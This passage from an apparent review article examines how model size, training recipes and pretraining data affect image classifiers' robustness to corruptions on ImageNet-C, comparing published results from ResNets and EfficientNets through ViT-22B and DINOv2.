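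Liu and colleagues also plot accuracy against corruption severity for eight networks, one from each family. They find that performance is highly consistent across severities, so the average over the five levels does not seem to hide a network that is accurate in light fog but much less accurate in heavy fog. The plot does not compare sizes within a family, so their evidence on size comes from the average scores.

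Their DenseNet results add a third size to the 2019 pair. DenseNet-201 has more layers than DenseNet-161 but fewer parameters (about 20 million against 28 million). The two have almost the same clean accuracy, 77.3% and 77.4%, but DenseNet-161 has the lower mCE, 66.4 against 68.4. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain the gains in this family, though a two-point difference between single networks is weak evidence for anything more specific.

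A better training recipe can lower corruption error more than added parameters do. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* lists a second, improved ResNet-50 with 79.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 65.5. Its mCE is 3.8 points lower than that of the ResNet-152 in the table, and it has less than half the parameters. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports a similar effect on clean accuracy. An improved recipe raises ResNet-50 to 78.8%, slightly above a ResNet-200 with the old recipe (78.2%). The same recipe raises ResNet-200 to 81.1%, so the larger network is still more accurate when both use it.

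ConvNeXt improves more steadily than the other convolutional series. Its mCE falls at every step, by 3.7, 2.7 and 2.2 points, though the last drop is the smallest even though that step more than doubles the number of parameters. The training recipe stays the same except for the rate of stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training to limit overfitting (learning details of the training pictures that don't help with new ones). The designers raised this rate from 0.1 in the smallest network to 0.5 in the two largest, but ConvNeXt-L still overfitted. Its final weights were significantly less accurate than a running average of its weights during training, and the designers used the average.

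The EfficientNet series is harder to read. Xie and colleagues trained each size in the ordinary way and with a method of their own called AdvProp:

| | B0 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| mCE, ordinary training | 70.7 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 59.4 |
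| mCE, AdvProp | 66.2 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

With ordinary training, mCE falls by 10 points from B0 to B4 but by only 1.3 from B4 to B7, with a rise at B5. Image size may partly explain the slowdown. Larger EfficientNets are designed for larger images, 380 by 380 pixels in B4's case. Xie and colleagues tested every network on corrupted images of 224 by 224, because the benchmark's designers had tuned the distortions for that size, so the mismatch in image size grew with the network.

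The published scores for B4 also differ. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* reports 71.1, more than 10 points worse than the score from Xie and colleagues, although the network has the same name and the same clean accuracy of 83.0%. Different image sizes in the corruption test might explain the gap. Comparing B0 from one paper with B4 from the other would show no improvement from the larger network.

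AdvProp lowers corruption error and also makes it fall more as networks grow. For each batch of training pictures, it creates a second batch of adversarial copies, altered to mislead the network, and trains on both. The two batches share nearly all the weights but have separate normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network to a standard range. At test time, the network keeps only the normalisation layers for ordinary pictures, so it is no larger than before. With AdvProp, mCE falls by 5.7 points between B4 and B7, more than four times as much as with ordinary training. The test pictures still measure 224 pixels, so their small size cannot fully explain the earlier stall. Xie and colleagues argue that AdvProp prevents overfitting and that large networks have more capacity to learn from strongly altered pictures.

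Training on adversarial images doesn't always reduce corruption error. When Liu and colleagues replaced the ordinary training images with adversarial ones, instead of training on both, the mCE of ResNet-50 rose from 76.7 to 84.7. Larger networks still did better under this harsher training. ResNet-101 scored 79.4 and ResNet-152 scored 75.6, which is 9.1 points lower than ResNet-50.

### Transformers up to 100 million parameters

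Small transformers gain the most from growth. DeiT's mCE drops by 16.5 points when its parameters rise from 5.7 to 22.1 million, and by another 6.1 points when they rise to 86.6 million. Two related designs in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* follow the same pattern. ConViT's mCE falls from 68.4 to 49.8 to 46.9 across its three sizes, and PiT's falls from 69.1 to 52.5 to 48.2. Each increase in size multiplies the parameter count by three to five.

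Clean accuracy also improves more slowly as the networks grow. DeiT gains 7.7 points from Ti to S and 2.1 points from S to B. The slower improvement in corruption error is therefore part of a general slowdown on this training set.

The design of a transformer can matter as much as its size. PVT-Small, a transformer that processes images at several scales, has 24.5 million parameters and the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S (79.9%), but its mCE is 12.3 points higher. PVT-Large has 61.4 million parameters, nearly three times as many as DeiT-S, yet its mCE of 59.8 is still 5.2 points higher than that of DeiT-S. Within the PVT family, mCE falls with each increase in size.

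In two ARES-Bench families, some increases in size bring little or no benefit. Swin improves by 7.1 points from T to S but by only 0.5 from S to B, although B has almost 80% more parameters than S. XCiT, another transformer variant, hardly changes. Its mCE is 49.9 with about 47 million parameters, 49.5 with 84 million and 49.8 with 189 million, while its clean accuracy rises from 82.4% to 83.0%. T2T, tested in the same study, improves from 53.2 to 49.8 to 48.0 between about 21 and 64 million parameters, so the benchmark can detect differences in this range.

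### Overfitting in the largest transformers

The most direct evidence that growth does not always reduce corruption error comes from vision transformers trained with their original recipe. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared ResNets with trained networks obtained from the inventors of the vision transformer. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, larger transformers were no more robust on ImageNet-C than smaller ones, and they did worse than ResNets of comparable size. The pattern changed with larger training sets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that clean accuracy showed the same pattern, which fits with transformers having to learn spatial relations from data.

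Liu and colleagues also tested vision transformers with low clean accuracy for their size. The small, base and large versions score 74.4%, 75.8% and 75.2% on clean pictures, with mCEs of 68.0, 65.7 and 64.6. They cite the base and large versions as a case where a larger model is not more robust, since the average over their ten test sets falls from 35.8 to 35.4. On ImageNet-C, the large version improves on the base version by only 1.1 points, with more than three times the parameters. DeiT-S has an mCE 10 points lower than the large version's, with 22 million parameters.

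Kaiming He and colleagues report that existing recipes for smaller models did not work for supervised training of the vision transformers ViT-L and ViT-H on ImageNet-1k, and that training often broke down numerically. Their own recipe was stable, but clean accuracy rose with network size only when they averaged the weights over the course of training. Without averaging, accuracy fell from 82.1% for ViT-B to 81.5% for ViT-L and 80.9% for ViT-H. With averaging, it rose from 82.3% to 82.6% and 83.1%.

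He and colleagues report corruption results only for the averaged networks. The mCE of these networks falls from 45.8 to 42.3 to 41.3 as the parameter count grows sevenfold, a total improvement of 4.5 points. The training recipe has a far larger effect than size when these results are compared with those of Liu and colleagues. ViT-B scores 45.8 in He and colleagues' study and 65.7 in Liu and colleagues', a difference of 20 points with no added parameters or training images.

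Corruption error falls much faster with model size under masked autoencoding than under supervised training. At the base size, masked autoencoding is worse, with an mCE of 51.7 against 45.8. The two methods are nearly level at the large size (41.8 and 42.3), and masked autoencoding is 7.5 points better at the huge size (33.8 against 41.3). In plain error rates, ViT-H misclassifies roughly 27% of corrupted images after masked pretraining and roughly 33% after supervised training.

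A likely reason is that hiding different patches on each pass turns one photograph into many training samples. He and colleagues point out that these random masks largely replace data augmentation, and they suggest that the main challenge for bigger models is to reduce overfitting. If so, the supervised networks lacked useful training signal, not parameters, and 1.28 million photographs can support a larger network than the supervised results suggest.

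Liu and colleagues also tested masked autoencoders and found a similar but weaker trend. Corruption error fell 6.8 points, from 50.6 for ViT-B to 43.8 for ViT-L, compared with the 9.9 points He and colleagues found. Their ViT-L was also slightly less accurate on clean images (85.1% against 85.9%). They did not test ViT-H, so their benchmark doesn't cover the steepest part of the series.

Smaller patches, which require more computation, may account for some of the improvement from ViT-L to ViT-H. But more computation does not always help. When He and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on 448-pixel images, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but mCE worsened by 3.0.

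Other ways of pretraining on the same photographs give better results than masking at the base size. *MultiMAE* (2022) compares several versions of ViT-B after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k:

- **Supervised training:** mCE 49.7, clean accuracy 81.8%
- **MAE:** mCE 51.6, clean accuracy 83.3%
- **MoCo-v3:** mCE 46.2, clean accuracy 82.8%
- **DINO:** mCE 45.5, clean accuracy 83.1%

MoCo-v3 and DINO learn without labels by comparing differently altered copies of a picture. The 6.1-point gap between DINO and MAE is as large as the gain from DeiT-S to DeiT-B. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) also found that pretraining a network to undo blur, noise or low resolution generally gave more robustness than masking patches, though these tasks resemble some of the test corruptions. Neither comparison tests these methods on networks as large as ViT-H, so it is unclear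 whether they would keep their lead over masking at that size.

### One recipe for every network

Since recipes matter so much, a fair test of size might train every network with the same one. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) did this in *RobustART* for 49 designs, including convolutional networks, transformers and a few networks that use neither convolution nor self-attention. Greater capacity improved robustness in almost all families, but some lightweight designs did not benefit from more parameters or more data. Their measure of robustness also covers adversarial attacks and small differences in how software decodes and resizes a picture.

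In Tang and colleagues' study, the five best networks on ImageNet-C were ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3. All five are convolutional, and four are the largest version of their design in the study. The group concluded that convolutional networks handle corruptions better than transformers of similar size. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* had earlier concluded that transformers have a natural advantage, but it compared networks with different training recipes. For instance, DeiT-S beats even the improved ResNet-50 in that paper by 10.9 points.

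Liu and colleagues object that aligned training, which uses one recipe for every network, leaves networks short of their best performance. This is especially relevant to large transformers, which He and colleagues could not train with the recipes that worked for small ones. A shared recipe can therefore make a large network look worse than it needs to. Using separate recipes avoids this problem, but it mixes the effect of size with the effect of the skill and effort that went into tuning each network.

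## Is the gain due to parameters or to pretraining data?

Organisations that can afford to train a very large classifier can usually also afford a very large training set. ViT-22B, Google's 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, was trained on about 4 billion JFT images, while the networks in the previous section were trained on 1.28 million. If a chart of corruption error against parameter count includes both kinds of model, any effect of the extra images will look like an effect of size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models and found a correlation of 0.59 between model size and training set size.

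Researchers mostly use large image collections for pretraining, then fine-tune the network on ImageNet-1k. To separate the effect of parameters from that of pretraining data, they can pretrain networks of different sizes on the same images, or pretrain one network on different numbers of images. These experiments mostly find that adding parameters lowers corruption error even when the images stay the same, and lowers it far more when there are many images.

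### Two ResNets, three amounts of data

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the most tightly controlled version of the experiment. They compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, which has 101 layers, each three times as wide, and has about 17 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. They pretrained each network on subsets of ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of about 13 million pictures, using every combination of subset and training length, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k.

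Each training step used 1,024 images, so the shortest schedule, of about 112,000 steps, amounted to 90 passes through the smallest subset, which had as many images as ImageNet-1k. The longest schedule was ten times as long.

Djolonga and colleagues published percentage reductions in error rather than error rates. They reported how much the larger network improved with more data and training, and how much lower its error was than ResNet-50's in each condition. Combining these figures puts all the ImageNet-C results on one scale, where 100 is the error of a ResNet-50 with the least data and the shortest training.

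| Pretraining pictures | Training steps | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101x3 | Reduction from the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 112,000 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 8.0% |
| 1.28 million | 457,000 | 96.4 | 85.4 | 11.4% |
| 1.28 million | 1.12 million | 95.8 | 91.8 | 4.2% |
| 5.2 million | 112,000 | 89.2 | 72.5 | 18.7% |
| 5.2 million | 457,000 | 80.9 | 64.9 | 19.8% |
| 5.2 million | 1.12 million | 79.8 | 77.3 | 3.1% |
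| 13 million | 112,000 | 87.5 | 68.2 | 22.1% |
| 13 million | 457,000 | 84.6 | 58.8 | 30.5% |
| 13 million | 1.12 million | 78.5 | 56.4 | 28.2% |

The larger network had lower corruption error in all nine conditions. Its advantage ranged from 3% to 31%, a wider range than the 5 to 20% the researchers give as a summary for all their test sets. When each network is trained for its best length, the advantage rises from 11% with 1.28 million images to 19% with 5.2 million and 28% with 13 million.

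Training for too long nearly erased the larger network's advantage on the two smaller subsets. With 5.2 million images, its error rose from 64.9 to 77.3 between the middle and the longest schedule, while ResNet-50's barely changed. Djolonga and colleagues think overfitting is the likely cause. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the larger network improved between 90 and 360 passes through the smallest subset and got worse between about 90 and 220 passes through the middle one.

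ResNet-50 gained little from the last increase in data, from 5.2 to 13 million images. Its best corruption error fell only from 79.8 to 78.5, and its error on the middle schedule rose. That rise may just be variation between training runs, in which case differences of three or four points in the table mean little. The larger network's best error fell by 8.5 points with the same increase.

Size helps less on the other test sets. These include new photographs, objects in unusual positions and video frames, and the video sets are scored in two ways. The larger network's advantage reached 25% on frames from ImageNet videos but never passed 11% on frames from YouTube. On four of the seven other measures, the larger network did slightly worse than ResNet-50 in one condition, always with the longest schedule and less than the full collection.

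Djolonga and colleagues repeated the experiment with equally large subsets of JFT. On ImageNet-C, the larger network's advantage grew from 12.8% with the least data and training to 27.2% with the most. Long training did no harm here. Even with only 1.28 million JFT images and the longest schedule, the larger network still had a 15.9% advantage, compared with 4.2% for the same number of ImageNet-21k images. How much a large network gains from a training set therefore depends on more than the number of images.

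### Transformers and ResNets on three collections

Bhojanapalli and colleagues covered more sizes and far more data. They tested networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, a version of JFT with 300 million pictures, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Their appendix gives the corruption accuracy of every network:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k (%) | ImageNet-21k (%) | JFT-300M (%) |
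|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 47.7 | 65.1 | 70.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 52.2 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 49.3 | 70.0 | 76.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | – | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50x1 | 23 | 46.1 | 53.0 | 51.3 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 51.1 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 53.4 | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 54.5 | 65.3 | 73.4 |

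These averages include the benchmark's four tuning corruptions, so they are not directly comparable with scores on the standard 15.

Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 lowers corruption accuracy by 2.9 points when the models are pretrained on ImageNet-1k, but raises it by 4.2 points with ImageNet-21k and by 8.4 with JFT. With 32-pixel patches, the changes are −1.0, +2.3 and +8.2. The design and the increase in parameters are the same each time, so the pretraining data determines whether the larger transformer is better or worse.

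ResNets improve with size on all three collections. From the smallest ResNet to the largest, corruption accuracy rises by 8.3 points with ImageNet-1k, 12.3 with ImageNet-21k and 22.2 with JFT. In this study, ResNet-101x3 makes 13% fewer errors on corrupted pictures than ResNet-50x1 after training on ImageNet-1k, 21% fewer after ImageNet-21k and 37% fewer after JFT. Djolonga and colleagues compared models of the same two sizes.

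Because the families cover different ranges of size, the figures below express these gains as the average change in corruption error per doubling of the parameter count. The transformer figures come from only two networks, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, while the ResNet figures compare the smallest ResNet with the largest.

| Pretraining collection | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | −3% | +3% |
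| ImageNet-21k | −5% | −7% |
| JFT-300M | −11% | −15% |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own plots. With JFT pretraining, errors fell steadily as networks grew, and transformers gained more from size than ResNets did. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, transformers kept this advantage on ImageNet-C but not on most other test sets.

The appendix also qualifies their claim that transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k do worse than ResNets of comparable size. The claim holds for ViT-L/16, which scores 49.3%, while the two ResNets closest to it in size score 51.1% and 53.4%. But ViT-B/16 scores 52.2%, higher than a ResNet with 207 million parameters.

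This comparison is more confounded than the one with two ResNets. The pretraining datasets differ in content and labels as well as size, so comparing columns doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images. Patch size also affects corruption accuracy. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, reducing ViT-L's patches from 32 to 16 pixels raises corruption accuracy by 5.0 points with almost no change in parameters, about twice the gain from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/32. Some of ViT-H/14's lead may therefore come from its smaller patches.

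### One network design and a billion Instagram pictures

Facebook released four sizes of ResNeXt-101, all pretrained on the same set of about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Orhan (2019) measured their corruption error in *Robustness properties of Facebook’s ResNeXt WSL models*. The networks differ only in the width of the 32 parallel paths in each layer, which rises from 8 in the smallest to 48 in the largest. The largest has about 829 million parameters. Orhan also tested the narrowest design trained only on ImageNet-1k.

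| Path width | Training pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ImageNet-1k only | 79.3 | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| 8 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 82.2 | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 84.2 | 48.8 | 65.0 |
| 32 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 85.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 |
| 48 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 85.4 | 45.7 | 61.8 |

At fixed data, mCE falls with every increase in width, by 2.9, 1.8 and 1.3 points, for a total of 6.0. Adding the Instagram pictures to the narrowest network lowers mCE by 14.9 points with no extra parameters. In plain error rates, the narrowest network misclassifies roughly 53% of corrupted pictures without the Instagram data and 41% with it, and the widest misclassifies roughly 36%.

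The effects of the two factors differ more in relative mCE, which falls by 25.5 points with the extra data and by only 3.8 with the extra width. Most of the gain from width therefore seems to come from better classification in general, whereas pretraining on the Instagram pictures greatly reduces the accuracy lost to corruption.

The size of the data effect depends on the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNeXt-101, a version with 64 narrower paths, has an mCE of 62.2 after training on ImageNet-1k alone. Against that baseline, the narrowest Instagram network is 10.5 points better instead of 14.9, which is still more than the whole gain from width. Orhan attributes the difference between the two narrowest networks to their training data. Facebook's procedure for training on the Instagram pictures may also have contributed, since it differed from the usual ImageNet procedure.

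Size looks more important on one score from ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark that alters a picture gradually over a series of frames. The score measures how often a network changes its answer from one frame to the next, relative to AlexNet. It falls from 46.1 to 38.8 with the Instagram pictures, then to 27.8 with the extra width. On a second score, based on changes in a network's five most likely answers, the data again accounts for more of the improvement.

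### When pictures are very scarce

Instagram supplied far more pictures than most applications will have. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied much smaller training sets. They built JANuS, a set of training collections for 100 ImageNet categories, and trained ResNets of three sizes on different amounts of it. The smallest standard budget was about 120,000 pictures.

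Larger networks were generally more robust, but the benefit was limited on small training sets. With 120,000 images or fewer, adding parameters could reduce robustness. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a similar drop in transformers trained on ImageNet-1k, but with ten times as many images. Transformers' greater dependence on training data may explain the difference.

JANuS is only indirect evidence about corruption. Feuer and colleagues measured robustness as the average accuracy on four test sets: new photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs that a ResNet-50 tends to get wrong. None contains artificial noise, blur or compression.

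On the same measure, more data reliably helped. A ResNet-50 scored 0.42 with 120,000 pictures, 0.51 with 240,000 and 0.66 with 1.2 million. Doubling the data again, to 2.4 million, raised the score only to 0.70. The choice of pictures also mattered. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.2 million pictures, scored 0.505 on these 100 categories, compared with 0.66 for the network trained on as many JANuS pictures, although its clean accuracy was higher (95.6% against 90.8%).

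Feuer and colleagues also examined more than 650 published models without controlling their training data. Of the 100 most robust, 54 came from the 86 models with over 100 million parameters, and 13 came from the 438 models with fewer than 50 million. A model in the largest group was thus about 20 times as likely to reach the top 100 as one in the smallest. That looks like a much stronger effect of size than in their own training runs, but the link between size and data can inflate such results.

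### Models trained on web pictures

Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison includes newer models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Their ImageNet-C column needs some care, because it contains neither corruption error nor mCE. It lists an attack success rate, the share of correct answers that a model loses when the pictures are corrupted. For ImageNet-C, they approximate it as

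(clean accuracy − corruption accuracy) / clean accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a rate of 25%, as does one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 30%. Zimmerli and colleagues used a random sample of 100,000 pictures from 19 corruption types at each severity, and the column shows the average over the five severities. The approximation misses pictures that a model gets right only after they are altered. On other tests, where the researchers could calculate the exact rate, the approximation was about 3 points too low on average.

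Several pairs of models in the study were trained on the same dataset but differ in size. The last column of the table shows the error rates converted to approximate corruption accuracy.

| Training pictures | Smaller and larger model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/32 → ViT-L/32 | 81.2 → 81.0 | 26.9 → 23.5 | 59 → 62 |
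| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/16 → ViT-L/16 | 80.3 → 85.0 | 25.1 → 21.3 | 60 → 67 |
| DFN-2B | CLIP B/16 → CLIP L/14 | 74.0 → 78.9 | 33.3 → 22.0 | 49 → 62 |
| LAION-2B and COYO-700M | EVA02 B/16 → EVA02 L/14 | 72.6 → 77.4 | 26.5 → 15.4 | 53 → 65 |

The larger model does better in all four pairs. The first pair has almost the same clean accuracy as the ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested, and a similar gain from size, so these are probably the same released networks and not independent evidence. In the second pair, the larger model also takes larger images (384 pixels instead of 224), which makes its gain harder to attribute to parameter count.

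The last two pairs are new. Each pair was trained on about 2 billion captioned web images and tested without any training on ImageNet's labels. Increasing the parameter count from about 150 million to 428 million, including the text encoder, lowers the attack success rate by 11 points in both pairs. The larger models also have slightly smaller patches, but the gains are still about three times those of the pairs trained on ImageNet-21k, which fits the pattern in the older experiments.

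The study also includes some models of equal size trained on different amounts of data. For CLIP's B/32 model, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has roughly five times as many pictures, lowers the error rate by only 0.9 points. For the larger L/14 model, moving from the 400-million-picture version of MetaCLIP to the 2.5-billion-picture version lowers it by 4.0 points. The comparison is loose because the two models use different collections, but the larger model again seems to benefit more from extra pictures.

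Zimmerli and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about size from a single formula fitted to all 36 models, with the logarithms of parameter count and training-set size as inputs. According to the fit, ten times as many parameters lower the attack success rate by 12.5 points, while ten times as many training images lower it by only 0.5. That would make data almost irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with Orhan's 14.9-point drop in mCE from data alone.

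The conflict arises partly because the fit's outcome is an average over six kinds of test, including geometric masks and artificial backgrounds, and ImageNet-C is only one of them. The formula also adds the effects of size and data together, so it cannot represent a benefit from size that depends on data.

The number of images is also a crude measure of training data. The best model in the comparison, from Meta's DINOv2 family, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of a dataset can matter more than its size.

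The models also classified ImageNet images in different ways. Some were fine-tuned, some used captions, and some had only a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's frozen outputs. The masked autoencoder in the comparison reaches 52.3% clean accuracy with a linear probe, while He and colleagues reached 83.6% with a fine-tuned ViT-B. Differences that large can easily distort a fit to 36 points.

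### Gains that need both

The gain has no single split between parameters and pretraining data, because the share credited to each depends on which is increased first. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results, corruption accuracy rises 27.3 points, from 46.1% for the smallest ResNet trained on ImageNet-1k to 73.4% for the largest trained on JFT. Parameters account for 8.3 of those points if the network is enlarged first and 22.2 if the dataset is enlarged first.

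The table splits each of three such gains into the part from a larger network on the small dataset, the part from more data for the small network, and the remainder, which appears only when both increase. The first two rows are in percentage points of corruption accuracy. The last row uses the error scale on which ResNet-50 started at 100, with each network at its best training length.

| Change in network and data | Total gain | Size alone | Data alone | Only with both |
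|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 → ResNet-152x4, ImageNet-1k → JFT-300M | 27.3 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 13.8 |
| ViT-B/16 → ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1k → JFT-300M | 23.9 | −2.9 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-101x3, 1.28 → 13 million pictures | 39.4 | 10.4 | 17.3 | 11.7 |

Between 30% and 51% of each gain requires both more parameters and more data. In the first two rows, this share is also about half on the logit scale, so the choice of scale doesn't create the effect.

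Small networks are limited by their capacity, while large ones are limited by the number of pretraining pictures. ResNet-50x1 scores slightly worse after pretraining on JFT's 300 million pictures than on ImageNet-21k's 13 million (51.3% against 53.0%), and ViT-B/32 scores 62.8% with either. More pictures of the same kind probably wouldn't help networks of that size, but the largest networks in both families were still improving with more data.

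The number of images a large network needs also depends on the training method. With ImageNet-1k as the only training data, transformers trained on labels with an early recipe got worse as they grew, while He and colleagues' masked autoencoders kept improving.

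## What do models with a billion or more parameters score?

The largest ResNet that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested has just under a billion parameters. Most corruption scores for models with about a billion parameters or more come from three papers, which cover eleven models. The best two misclassify roughly 15 or 16% of corrupted pictures, compared with about 61% for ResNet-50. Parameter count predicts the ranking poorly, and a model with 18 billion parameters does worse than several with about one billion. Only some of the scores are comparable because the research teams used different training pictures, image sizes and ways of adapting their models to ImageNet.

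### ViT-22B

The largest of the eleven is Google's ViT-22B, with 21.7 billion parameters. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, 2023) trained it for about three passes through the 4 billion images in JFT, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k with 384-pixel images. It misclassified 16.3% of ImageNet-C images, just over half the 29.9% error rate of ViT-L/32, which has 307 million parameters.

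The two models differ in patch size as well as parameter count. ViT-22B uses 14-pixel patches, so it divides a 384-pixel image into about five times as many patches as ViT-L/32 does. Halving the patch width to 16 pixels by itself raised the score of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' JFT-pretrained ViT-L/32 from 70.9% to 76.1%.

The training images probably differ too. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues took the ViT-L/32 score from a 2022 study by Tran and colleagues, and their table doesn't list that model's training data. Its score of 70.1% is close to the 70.9% above and well over the 65.1% that Bhojanapalli and colleagues found after ImageNet-21k pretraining, which suggests that it was pretrained on JFT-300M. If so, ViT-22B had about 13 times as many pretraining images.

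ViT-H/14 is a better comparison for ViT-22B than ViT-L/32 is, because it has the same patch size as ViT-22B. It has 632 million parameters and scored 78.7% after pretraining on JFT-300M. ViT-22B leads it by 5.0 points, compared with 13.6 points over ViT-L/32. ViT-22B makes 23% fewer errors than ViT-H/14 with 34 times as many parameters, or about 5% fewer per doubling. Between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, with the same JFT pretraining, errors fell 15% per doubling. The comparison with ViT-22B is approximate, because its average covers 16 corruption types and the older one covers 19. ViT-22B's extra training images may also account for some of its lead.

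ViT-22B seems to lose little accuracy when images are corrupted. An appendix reports that a version fine-tuned at 384 pixels has a clean accuracy of 90.4%, about 7 points above the model's score on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The equivalent drop is about 37 points for ResNet-50 and 20 for ConvNeXt-L. However, ViT-22B's two scores come from separate fine-tuning runs that used different loss functions, the formulas that measure a model's errors during training.

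How a team adapts a model still affects its corruption accuracy at this size. Tran and colleagues had improved ViT-L/32 from 70.1% to 71.3% by adding layers that let one network act as several slightly different ones and an output layer that allows for uncertain labels. When Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues tried these methods on ViT-22B, corruption accuracy fell to 81.0% in one version and 80.9% in another. They had added the new layers only during fine-tuning, because repeating the pretraining would have cost too much, and they suspect the layers could not learn properly in that time.

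The unmodified ViT-22B was also the best calibrated on corrupted pictures. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, was 0.01, compared with 0.05 for ViT-L/32 and 0.18 and 0.17 for the two modified versions of ViT-22B.

### Clean accuracy levels off first

Two smaller Google models, ViT-G with 1.8 billion parameters and ViT-e with 3.9 billion, would have made a better comparison. ViT-e was trained on the same images as ViT-22B. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues tested ViT-G and ViT-e on several sets of altered or unusual images but reported no ImageNet-C score for either. The table shows the two models' linear-probe results with 224-pixel images.

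| | ViT-G | ViT-e | ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 1.8 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, clean (%) | 88.98 | 89.26 | 89.51 |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs (%) | 81.32 | 82.51 | 83.15 |
| ObjectNet, household objects in varied scenes (%) | 69.55 | 71.54 | 74.30 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because they fool a classifier (%) | 78.79 | 81.56 | 83.80 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings and other renditions (%) | 91.74 | 94.33 | 94.27 |

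ViT-22B is 0.25 points more accurate than ViT-e on clean pictures and 2.76 points more accurate on ObjectNet. The larger model therefore makes 2% fewer errors on clean pictures and 10% fewer on ObjectNet. After fine-tuning at 384 pixels, both models reach 90.44% on clean pictures, but ViT-22B scores 74.6% on ObjectNet and ViT-e scores 70.6%.

A model can therefore keep improving on unusual pictures after its clean accuracy has almost stopped rising. But this depends on the test set, since the linear probes show no gain on ImageNet-R between ViT-e and ViT-22B. None of these sets, including ObjectNet, tests robustness to image corruption.

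Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on shifted images "in line with the improvements on ImageNet". They also note a significant gain on ObjectNet even though ImageNet accuracy had saturated, which fits poorly with that conclusion. Whether the gain counts as effective robustness depends on the trend line. Their conclusion is based on the four shifted datasets in the table, so it can't establish how corruption error changes with size.

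### DINOv2 and its distilled smaller versions

Meta's DINOv2 family has ImageNet-C scores at four sizes, the largest with 1.1 billion parameters. *DINOv2* (2023) describes transformers trained without labels on 142 million images. About 112 million of those came from the full ImageNet collection or from a web search for images resembling ImageNet's, so the training set suits the benchmark well. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear probe on ImageNet-1k with 224-pixel images.

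| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 21 | 81.1 | 54.4 | Distilled from ViT-g |
| ViT-B/14 | 85 | 84.5 | 42.7 | Distilled from ViT-g |
| ViT-L/14 | 307 | 86.3 | 31.5 | Distilled from ViT-g |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,100 | 86.5 | 28.2 | Trained from scratch |

The parameter counts come from OpenCodePapers, an archived leaderboard. It ranks the corruption scores alongside ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7, so the scores are evidently mCEs too.

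mCE almost halves from the smallest model to the largest, as the plain error rate falls from roughly 43% to 22%. The first two steps up in size each lower mCE by more than 11 points. The last lowers it by 3.3 points but raises clean accuracy by only 0.2, so corruption error was still falling when clean accuracy had nearly levelled off.

However, only the largest model was trained from scratch. The other three were trained by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Distillation can make a small network much better than one of the same size trained from scratch, so the table doesn't show the effect of size alone.

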